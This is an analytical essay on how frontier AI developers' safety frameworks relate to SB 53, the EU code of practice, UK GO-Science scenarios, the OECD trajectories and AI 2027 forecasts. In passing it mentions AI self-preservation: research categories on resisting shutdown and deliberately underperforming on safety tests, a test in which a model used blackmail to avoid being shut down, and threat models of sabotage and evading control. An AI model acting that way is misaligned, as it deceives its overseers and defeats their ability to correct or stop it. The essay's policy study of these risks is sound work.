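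A company has to decide how a disaster could happen before it can test for one, so every safety framework is based on a set of threat scenarios. California and the European Union now expect developers to write and follow these frameworks. If lawmakers also took their list of threats from the companies, developers have decided which dangers the public rules cover.

### The threats that companies test for

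Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon of this kind without recruiting one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. The third covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily, and give so much access, that the systems could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. The fourth covers AI that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

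OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until it has adequate safeguards. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate. The framework also lists five "research categories", such as resisting shutdown and deliberately underperforming on safety tests, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds.

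Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and models that speed up AI research or undermine human control. In April 2026 the company added lower thresholds for some of these risks to catch harm that is significant but not severe.

### How a threat scenario becomes a threshold

In OpenAI's work on biological weapons, for example, the scenario is that someone with a basic technical background uses a model to create a known biological threat. OpenAI bases a High threshold on this scenario, which a model crosses if it gives such a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Specialists then write tests of the sensitive information a person would need at each of five stages, from the first idea to release. OpenAI also tests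 whether the model can use outside tools directly, such as by ordering materials online.

OpenAI decides in advance which scores on its automated tests would suggest that a model has crossed the threshold. A group of its leaders reviews the scores with other evidence and can ask for deeper studies, such as laboratory trials. The group makes a recommendation, and the company's top leadership decides.

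Companies also judge models against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons includes the best AI models of 2023 in its baseline. A model that adds little to what people could do in 2023 might add a lot to what they could do in 2021, so two companies could test the same model and disagree about whether it is dangerous.

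Test results can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models passed most of its quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments to act, but its case was weak because it was uncertain itself.

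Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that warn when a model may be approaching a dangerous level. If a model triggers one but the company judges that it is still far from the danger, the company can change the threshold. That is sensible if the original threshold was too sensitive, but the company that sets the threshold also decides whether it was too sensitive. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

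### The European and Californian lists

The European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that they must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights and society, and develop scenarios for each risk they identify. European officials therefore set part of the list of risks but leave developers to write the scenarios.

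California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Large developers must publish a framework and their risk assessments, and report serious incidents to the state.

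The table shows when each threat entered or left the companies' own frameworks and whether the public rules name it.

| Threat | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU code (July 2025) | SB 53 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Since 2023 | Since 2023 | Biological since 2024, chemical later | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Removed February 2026 | Research only since April 2025 | Added after 2024 | Yes | Yes |
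| Cyberattacks | Under assessment, then removed February 2026 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 | Yes | Yes, if a model acts without meaningful oversight |
| Loss of control | As autonomy in 2023, as sabotage since 2026 | As autonomy in 2023, research only since April 2025 | As autonomy in 2024, now as stealth | Yes | Yes |
| AI that automates AI research | Since October 2024 | Separate category since April 2025 | Since 2024 | Not one of the four | No |
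| Harmful manipulation | No | As persuasion, 2023 to April 2025 | Since September 2025 | Yes | No |

The dates give some support to the claim that companies set the list. All three companies had frameworks more than a year before the public rules, and Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that such frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Anthropic makes a weaker claim, that the principles behind them "helped to inform" early AI policy. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic said the law would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed.

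The companies have most clearly influenced the form of the rules. Under SB 53, a developer faces fines if it breaks promises that it wrote itself, so it can reduce its risk of fines by promising little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that "mere transparency is insufficient". The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says that signatories will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, and the leading developers do much to determine what that is.

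Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents for the regulators. This probably prevents California from fining them for breaking their more ambitious promises, though it may also make the companies more willing to make such promises.

Governments were preparing for biological attacks and cyberattacks decades before any company tested whether a chatbot could help with them. OpenAI's Critical threshold uses a category of dangerous agents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention drew up more than twenty years earlier. In October 2023, six weeks after Anthropic published its first framework and before OpenAI published one, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It singled out models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. SB 53 lists almost the same threats, so California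 could have taken its list from the White House. But developers were also talking to the White House that year, so they could have influenced the order.

Outside experts also advised both sides. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for the regulators, credits METR with the original proposal. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter describe themselves on the website *AI Act Documents* as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. The companies also borrow from one another. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing threats and that its own reports parallel Anthropic's. Twelve frameworks with similar lists are therefore much weaker evidence than twelve independent judgements would be.

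The lists of threats differ enough to suggest that lawmakers did not simply copy the companies. All three company frameworks have a threshold for AI that automates AI research, but California's SB 53 does not mention it and the EU does not include it among the four risks that developers must always assess. Both sets of public rules include nuclear weapons, which OpenAI has downgraded and Anthropic has removed. California also set a far lower bar for harm, at 50 people killed or gravely injured or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework covers events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

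SB 53 has also kept threats on a company's list after the company dropped them from its own policy. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that the compliance plan Anthropic published in December 2025 covers cyberattacks and nuclear risks. Two months later, Anthropic removed both from its own policy. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gave no explanation and suggest that it may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

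Companies therefore had more influence over how the rules work than over which threats the rules cover. Federal law could change that. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed rules covering four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. If Congress adopted that list, it would regulate automated research largely on the basis of scenarios and data from developers. The proposal is also stricter than SB 53 because it would make developers answer to a government agency with the authority to act on their test results (Anthropic, 2026).

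### Manipulation as a test case

OpenAI and the EU made opposite decisions about manipulation within three months, which makes it a useful test of who sets the list of threats. OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion, saying that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed societal solutions. OpenAI said it would continue to ban the use of its products for political campaigning and to investigate influence operations.

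In July 2025 the EU code made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that its signatories must address. In September Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presents the threshold as a product of the company's own research and does not mention the EU. In May 2026 OpenAI returned manipulation to its list of risks, in the document it wrote to meet the European and Californian rules.

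OpenAI did not set the European list of threats, which brought back manipulation, a category the company had dropped. But the category has little content so far. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger, with examples, for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It has no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring models after release is often a better defence than testing them beforehand. Google DeepMind also calls its manipulation threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

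OpenAI may be right about influence operations, which depend on who uses a model and how many people they reach. However, monitoring a model after release cannot prevent its release. A regulator that names a threat but relies on the developer to define the threshold may end up with no test for that threat. California's SB 53 does not even list manipulation among its catastrophic risks. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for people using a model to manipulate others.

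### Harms without a threshold

None of the three frameworks sets a threshold for job losses, mass surveillance or the concentration of power in a few companies, all of which critics raise as dangers of AI. Anthropic comes closest to covering the concentration of power, because it justifies its threshold for automated research partly by the risk of a sudden shift in the global balance of power. But its framework has no test for whether an AI company has become too powerful.

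OpenAI's selection criteria help explain the gap. To qualify for tracking, a harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Mass unemployment could be severe, but it would probably build over years and leave governments time to respond. Surveillance might not count as new, because states already do it without advanced AI. Reasonable criteria can therefore exclude most of the harms that spread slowly through society, which are also the harms most closely tied to ordinary sales of AI.

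Public bodies have narrowed the subject too. Before SB 53, California's governor asked three academic and policy leaders for advice on governing AI. In the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) say that they do not cover AI's effects on work, the environmental impact of data centres or the full range of possible misuse. They say they focused on the most advanced models because of how they understood the governor's request, so a politician's question ruled out some harms. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had broader concerns. They named 14 goals for AI regulation, including fairness, privacy and economic security, although preventing harm was by far the most common.

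The companies defend their focus on catastrophe as a matter of priorities. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and says its usage rules and research on AI's effects on society address other concerns. Testing a model before release is also better suited to assessing whether one person could use it to build a weapon than to assessing its effect on unemployment, which depends on what thousands of employers do.

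The division still affects who has to act. Anthropic's own policy requires the company to act if a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic also has thresholds for job losses, in the framework it wrote for the US government in June 2026, where rising unemployment triggers successive policies. If AI pushes unemployment to 10 per cent, those policies would mostly have to be carried out by the government.

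### How the companies moved their own thresholds

When OpenAI dropped persuasion, it also abolished its "low" and "medium" risk levels, which it said had played no practical role. Fortune (2025) noted that the company had previously promised not to release any model above medium risk. Several safety experts praised the clearer categories, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, voiced concerns.

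OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind likewise takes account of what other companies' models can already do. A law that simply enforced these frameworks would also enforce their exceptions.

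Anthropic made the largest change. It had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if necessary, although a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the commitment with promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed its threshold for automated research:

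| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |

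Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor, when a pause would hurt Anthropic the most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it has not committed to doing so.

Its main argument is that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that governments have moved slowly and that no company could meet the highest security standards alone. The argument is plausible, but it also allows Anthropic to keep selling better models, and Anthropic judges for itself whether it is in the lead.

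Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Under the old policy, Anthropic also had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. The new policy adds regular public reports on risk, including from models that Anthropic uses only internally. But Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework".

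The same revision removed a threshold that Anthropic was close to reaching, which covered models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said that its latest model had not crossed this threshold but that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the company dropped the threshold and the duty to explain how it had reduced the risks from any model that crossed it. Anthropic was not avoiding the subject, since it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model. But a regulator that had built a rule on the old threshold would have lost the rule's trigger just as a model was close to meeting it.

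The remaining threshold for automated research depends heavily on how a company defines speed. Anthropic counts progress as doubled if one year brings as much as two years would have brought at the old rate. Because progress compounds, if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by nine, a year of doubled progress multiplies it by 81. OpenAI's Critical threshold is met if a superhuman research agent appears, or if a new generation of models arrives in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. Google DeepMind says only that progress must accelerate "substantially".

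Anthropic revised its definition again in July 2026. Under the new definition, a model does not meet the test of speed if AI is making research dramatically faster but other obstacles keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic reasons that the trend would then probably continue rather than accelerate. A model that could replace the company's whole research staff would still cross the threshold.

METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is close to Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's. METR measured progress only on well-specified tasks, so its figure does not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The exact wording of the threshold matters because, if Anthropic crossed it, the two promises to delay would apply and any heavily redacted risk report would need an outside review.

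## The UK government's AI scenarios for 2030

AI developers wrote the scenarios, goals and thresholds in the previous four cases. The UK government writes its own AI scenarios, so developers can influence them mainly through the evidence officials read and the experts they consult. GO-Science, the office of the government's chief scientific adviser, published the current set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. It worked with the science and technology department and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. The adviser, Angela McLean, wants departments to use the scenarios as "a shared baseline". That makes their plans easier to compare, but if the set omits a plausible future, every department that relies on it will omit it too.

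### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

Officials first used the method in 2023, to prepare scenarios for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) was written by January 2024 but published more than a year later. It drew on more than 70 experts from industry, academia and government. The work was hurried, and in a companion paper GO-Science thanked experts for helping "often with unreasonable deadlines".

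The team chose five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how much people use it and how far countries cooperate. Each became an axis with two extreme but plausible ends, which gives 32 combinations. The team then compared each end with the ends of the other axes and removed combinations it found implausible or incoherent, a technique called morphological analysis. That left 13, and experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.

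Individual judgements have a large effect in the middle step. Any pair of ends, such as very capable AI with little use, appears in eight of the 32 combinations, so a team that rules out one pair removes a quarter of the futures before anyone votes. GO-Science's 2026 account of the method gives the totals but not the rejected pairs, so readers cannot check this step from it.

For the new set, GO-Science rewrote the evidence and narratives but mostly kept the old axes. It split job losses and adoption into separate axes, bringing the total to six. Six axes allow 64 combinations of extremes, but GO-Science does not describe a second round of elimination or voting. Four of the five new scenarios are based on old ones. Each new scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every axis.

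| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and that the best systems are affordable. A high score for labour displacement means that AI mostly replaces workers instead of helping them.

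In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, AI shares fall sharply and AI adds little to economic growth. Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best closed ones, which spreads both the economic benefits and the means to launch cyberattacks. In the next two scenarios, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, firms replace their staff, two American companies take most of the market and much of the profit leaves Britain. In Take-Off, AI that automates AI research improves itself rapidly while the United States and China race each other and neglect safety.

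### What the rules leave out

GO-Science decided not to estimate how likely each scenario was or assume any policy response from the UK government. Leaving out policy responses lets officials add a policy to each scenario and see what changes.

In an annex, however, GO-Science goes further than the rule. It assumes in all five scenarios that neither regulation nor a public backlash has prevented the events described, and it does not limit this to British regulation. AI progress slows in Slow Burn because of shortages of computing power and data and the limits of current methods, and in Open Frontier because conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Governments do not agree to slow AI down in any of the five scenarios.

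CFG had included a controlled path, "Licensed Utopia", the year before, so others were considering such a future. Officials can add a British policy to the scenarios fairly easily, but an agreement between the United States and China would change almost everything else in them. When Amodei called for such agreements in September, departments using the shared baseline had no scenario for testing how one would affect Britain.

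### Why "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn"

In "AI Disappoints", from the 2023 set, AI improves more slowly than many people expected and investors start looking for the next big thing. GO-Science explains in an annex that the scenario that replaced it, "Slow Burn", better reflects "how AI is unlikely to conclusively disappoint". Even if the models barely improved, companies could find new ways to build products with them.

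There was good evidence for raising the low end of the capability scale. ChatGPT went from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to 800 million in late 2025, and capital spending by the largest technology companies more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. In METR's tests, AI completed increasingly long software tasks. Progress since June also supports the decision. In Slow Burn, AI is still limited at producing novel insights in 2030, but by November 2026 OpenAI had a model producing groundbreaking mathematics.

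But whether AI disappoints depends on people's expectations as well as its capabilities, and expectations have risen as the models have improved. Slow Burn still includes a market correction, considerable public opposition and "minimal economic uplift", which would disappoint investors who bought AI shares at the peak. GO-Science also cites official figures showing that only about a quarter of British firms used AI in 2026, and that fewer than a third of employees in those firms used it. An economic disappointment was therefore still plausible, and the scenario still describes one under a different name. The new name is easier to defend than the reason given for it, because the office's own manual advises against negative names for scenarios.

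"Unlikely" is also a judgement about likelihood, which GO-Science had said was outside the report's scope. The report contains other such judgements. McLean writes in the foreword that AI will clearly have "a profound impact by 2030", and a key finding states, without citing a source, that gains from AI "are expected to become the main source" of continued productivity growth in Britain. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the inclusion of Slow Burn among the scenarios. The evidence supports the higher floor for capability, but these confident statements about the economy reflect the prevailing story about AI more than the evidence.

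Two of the five updated scenarios show AI progress slowing, compared with one in 2023, because GO-Science cut the capability score of Open Frontier's predecessor from 3 to 1. But scores from the two sets are hard to compare, since a system that scores 1 in the new set writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity.

GO-Science has changed its treatment of safety in a way that developers are unlikely to have chosen. In the 2023 set, it gave two scenarios the top score for capability and scored them 1 and 4 for safety. It has since merged them into Take-Off, which scores 1 for safety. The set no longer includes a scenario in which extremely capable AI mostly stays under control, which is what the leading developers say they are trying to build.

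### How many of the sources come from developers

Of the 160 references GO-Science lists, 23 (14 per cent) name one of six AI developers, or a team within one, as the author. Anthropic has 11, OpenAI five, Google three, Amazon two, and Meta and Microsoft one each.

Adding statements by these companies' executives, and news reports whose headlines relay such statements, brings the total to 28, or 17.5 per cent. The five additions are an essay by Sam Altman, a post by Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind, two news reports of claims by Altman and one of a claim by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. At least a dozen research papers on the list also had lead authors who worked for developers, and including those would raise the share to about a quarter.

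These totals do not show that developers controlled the evidence. The research group Epoch AI also has 11 references under its own name. Five of Anthropic's 11 concern dangers, failures or misuse of its models, including a test in which a model used blackmail to avoid being shut down. All five of OpenAI's are product announcements or documentation.

What each source supports matters more. A source sets a scenario's range if removing it would move the end of an axis, and otherwise it only illustrates the scenario.

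GO-Science cites, for example, a news report of Altman's goal of an automated AI researcher by 2028. It uses the report, with four other sources, to support the statement that developers want AI to develop its successors and already use it to speed up research. It does not use Altman's date. Take-Off begins in 2029, the year after his deadline, but the 2023 team had already put two scenarios at the top of the capability scale nearly two years before he announced the goal.

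The second essay listed under Altman's name was written by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean, a researcher at the AI Futures Project. GO-Science gives only the front page of Altman's blog as its address, but the title is that of their *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (Patel and Dean, 2025). The essay opens with a quotation from Altman, which may explain the mistake. GO-Science cites it for the statement that China's capacity to produce energy "will likely provide an advantage over longer timelines". Patel and Dean raised this as a question and said they had no hard conclusions. The idea fits the two slow scenarios, in which China gains ground on the United States, so it may have influenced them, but that influence would not have come from OpenAI.

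GO-Science cites a May 2025 Anthropic document for its claim that AI systems crossed critical thresholds that year, "having been found to 'substantially increase the risk of severe misuse'". Anthropic had tightened its safeguards because it could not rule this danger out, not because it had found it. Officials presented that uncertainty as a finding, which makes the technology look more dangerous than Anthropic had reported. The range of the scenarios does not depend on the claim, because the 2023 set already included severe misuse.

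GO-Science also uses Anthropic's data to represent the whole AI market. It writes that 99 per cent of AI adoption is for computer-based, cognitive tasks and cites Anthropic's index, which tracks how people use Claude. Anthropic sells a language model, so its data will include very little of the AI that runs warehouses or guides vehicles. The error could lead a department to underestimate how exposed manual work already is to AI.

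The most important gap involves evidence that was not yet public. GO-Science says that training after pretraining "has recently enabled the most substantial performance improvements". Its only two sources for this, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4.5 and the post by Vinyals, are from 2025. The statement may still have been right, but OpenAI's loss record suggests that pretraining had begun to improve much faster in February, four months before the scenarios appeared. OpenAI did not publish that record until November 2026, so someone working from public sources could not have known this.

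### Who took part from industry

Thirteen government departments and bodies contributed to the workshops for the 2026 set of scenarios. GO-Science also names 16 outside experts who reviewed the work or gave advice. Three of them are listed under companies: Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; Francesca Rossi of IBM; and Mark Enzer of the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald. Legg is the only one of the 16 listed under a leading AI developer.

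The list understates the ties to developers because it gives affiliations but not interests. It lists Anton Korinek, later an author of Anthropic's economic scenarios, under the University of Virginia and omits that he advised Anthropic before joining the company.

Legg's influence may also extend beyond his review. GO-Science takes its definition of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a person, from a Google DeepMind paper that he co-wrote. The UK scenarios measure progress by how many cognitive tasks AI performs better than people. No other developer's source comes as close to setting a range, but this is a natural measure that officials could have chosen without him. GO-Science says it changed the axes after comments from reviewers, but doesn't say which reviewer asked for what.

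### The OECD's four trajectories

In February 2026 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a paper that covers the same period with less involvement from industry. Six OECD staff wrote it and interviewed eight university researchers and one official from the UK's AI Security Institute. The paper lists no AI company affiliation for any of the nine. Some already had views on the subject, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who are well known for warning about the dangers of AI.

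The OECD team still needed data from developers. It reports results from a test created by OpenAI, in which graders rated the best AI system's work as equal to or better than a professional's 47.6 per cent of the time, on tasks from 44 occupations.

| Progress by 2030 | What AI can do, according to the OECD | Matching UK scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Roughly what it could do in 2025 | None |
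| Slows | Clearly defined tasks that take a person hours or days | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| Continues | Many professional digital tasks that take about a month | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
| Accelerates | Cognitive work at or above human level | Take-Off |

The UK set has no equivalent of the OECD's stall scenario, in which AI levels off at twice the task length it could manage in 2025, or about four hours for software. The OECD paper's evidence ended in October 2025. GO-Science cites METR's figure of about 12 hours for February 2026, the month the paper came out, so that version of the stall was already out of date when it was published. But a stall at a higher level was still possible. GO-Science could have kept the scenario and raised the plateau to the 2026 level, which would have given departments an easy way to test any plan that works only if AI keeps improving.

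The OECD team gives reasons to believe and to doubt each trajectory. For example, progress might accelerate because AI helps to find better algorithms, or it might not because energy runs short and new ideas become harder to find. GO-Science discusses such evidence by axis, so readers have to work out for themselves what counts against a particular scenario.

Neither GO-Science nor the OECD gives probabilities, but the OECD team asked its nine experts what they expected. Their answers matched the two middle trajectories, though the experts had little confidence in those answers and all considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. An official who reads this learns roughly where informed opinion lay, without a falsely precise number. GO-Science consulted more people and could have published a similar summary.

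The resemblance between the two sets is weak evidence that either is right, because they are not independent. GO-Science thanks 16 experts, including Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, and the AI Security Institute contributed to both sets. One sentence about what robots can do in the fastest scenario is almost identical in both. GO-Science lists the OECD paper in its references but never cites it in the text. It does cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which the OECD paper contributed, according to a note published with the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. The UK scenarios seem to have been influenced more by other public bodies than by any AI company.

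### How one department used the scenarios

GO-Science says departments have used the earlier scenarios widely, but it describes only one application in detail. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the new set to test its plans. It assumed high AI capability, on the grounds that the important question was how Britain would deploy, govern and profit from advanced AI, not whether it would exist. It therefore kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and dropped both scenarios in which progress slows.

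The department interviewed people from the AI sector, along with clinicians, regulators and academics, to check whether its versions were credible. The account gives no indication that a company asked it to drop the slow scenarios. Officials narrowed the set themselves, which could have an effect similar to removing slow progress from the invented example, where the most drastic policy then came out best. Slow Burn, in which AI displaces few workers in health, would be the hardest test of a plan to recruit fewer staff because AI will soon do their work.

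Hospitals could be slow to use advanced AI even if the department is right that it is coming. The department kept adoption as one of its uncertainties, but all three scenarios it chose score 4 or 5 for adoption. GO-Science acknowledges that legal, cultural and organisational barriers could keep adoption low even if AI becomes highly capable. None of its five scenarios shows that future, so the department could not have chosen one.

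## Forecasters outside the AI companies and their ties to them

Officials who want a second opinion on the developers' forecasts can turn to non-profit groups, academics, expert surveys and prediction markets. Few of these are entirely separate from the developers, because some forecasters used to work for them, some take their money, and nearly all need their data.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known AI scenario from outside the companies. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. He wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. Larsen had founded an AI safety advocacy group, and Lifland ranks second on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme, according to the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that Kokotajlo runs.

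The scenario follows a fictional American company whose AI takes over its coding and then its research, while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. The authors drew on tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and they deliberately described one path in detail. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to examine, although a vague one is more likely to be true. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance of coming true.

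Lifland says the dates in AI 2027 were close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and he recalls in a comment on the AI Futures Project blog that Lifland's was 2030 or 2032. Both were later than the year in the title.

JD Vance, the US vice-president, said in a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read the scenario. On a fundraising page, the AI Futures Project (2025) reported about a million visitors to the scenario's website and about 35 tabletop exercises. Kokotajlo says the group talks to people in government, but this is not its main priority. None of this is evidence that an official took a budget or threshold from the scenario. But Sarma and colleagues use it as their main example of one of three broad views about AI progress, so it has at least influenced the range of opinion that RAND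 presents to officials.

Some critics objected to the scenario's form. The economist Tyler Cowen thought the authors should have submitted it to a journal, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considered it a narrative presented as a forecast. A more technical objection concerns how the underlying forecast extended METR's record of the longest tasks that AI can complete. It allowed each doubling of that length to take less time than the last, an assumption that can greatly change the result.

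| Task length AI must reach | Time needed if every doubling takes six months | Time needed if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 44 months | 32 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 86 months | 47 months |

With the accelerating curve, the length of task AI can complete becomes infinite after 60 months, whatever the starting length. Much of the result therefore comes from the assumed shape of the curve rather than the measurements. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project conceded that people strongly disagree about the shape, that the choice can produce vastly different predictions, and that nobody knows what task length would be enough to replace human programmers. Lifland had been wary of the original model, which gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while his own median was 2030.

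### The authors' revisions

In late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his date for human-level AI from about 2027 to about 2030, according to Sarma and colleagues. After news articles discussed the change, he and his coauthors published a correction in January saying their median forecasts had shifted gradually. Longterm Wiki reproduces the correction in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

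The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for a milestone called Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automated Coder is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August the authors shortened their timelines slightly and estimated that AI was advancing at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in their scenario. They also listed the scenario's wrong predictions, such as that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026.

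For the August update, the authors relied heavily on a developer's data. Their preferred method starts from *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In its simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially until AI can replace the engineers:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(final uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a doubling time of five months, a final uplift of 20 and a present uplift of 2. Only the present uplift changes in the table.

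| Present uplift | Where the figure comes from | Months remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Top of the range in a METR study, which METR thought was too low | 33 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 | Anthropic's survey of its staff | 13 |

The estimated doubling time also depends partly on Anthropic's staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That implies a doubling about every two months. The forecasters corrected for an unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo then chose a longer doubling time, partly out of deference to other researchers. He and his colleagues think Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift, but they have no comparable figures from outside the companies to use instead.

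Kokotajlo found it striking that estimates based on uplift, task length and company revenue all gave him roughly the same date "independently". But he chose the inputs for all three, and the authors admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement is therefore much better evidence for the arithmetic than for the assumptions.

The authors also clarified what they were forecasting. Their dates now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Their earlier documents implied that the dates allowed for such delays, but some of the authors had assumed there would be none. An official who read the earlier dates as plain predictions would have misunderstood what some of the authors were forecasting.

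### What a non-profit forecaster can gain

The AI Futures Project sells no AI. It gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave $1.44 million in 2025, and from private donors, who gave another $3.05 million. Jaan Tallinn, who finances much of the fund, also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Nothing suggests that he influenced the forecasts, but officials who consult the group for a view independent of Anthropic's should know about the connection.

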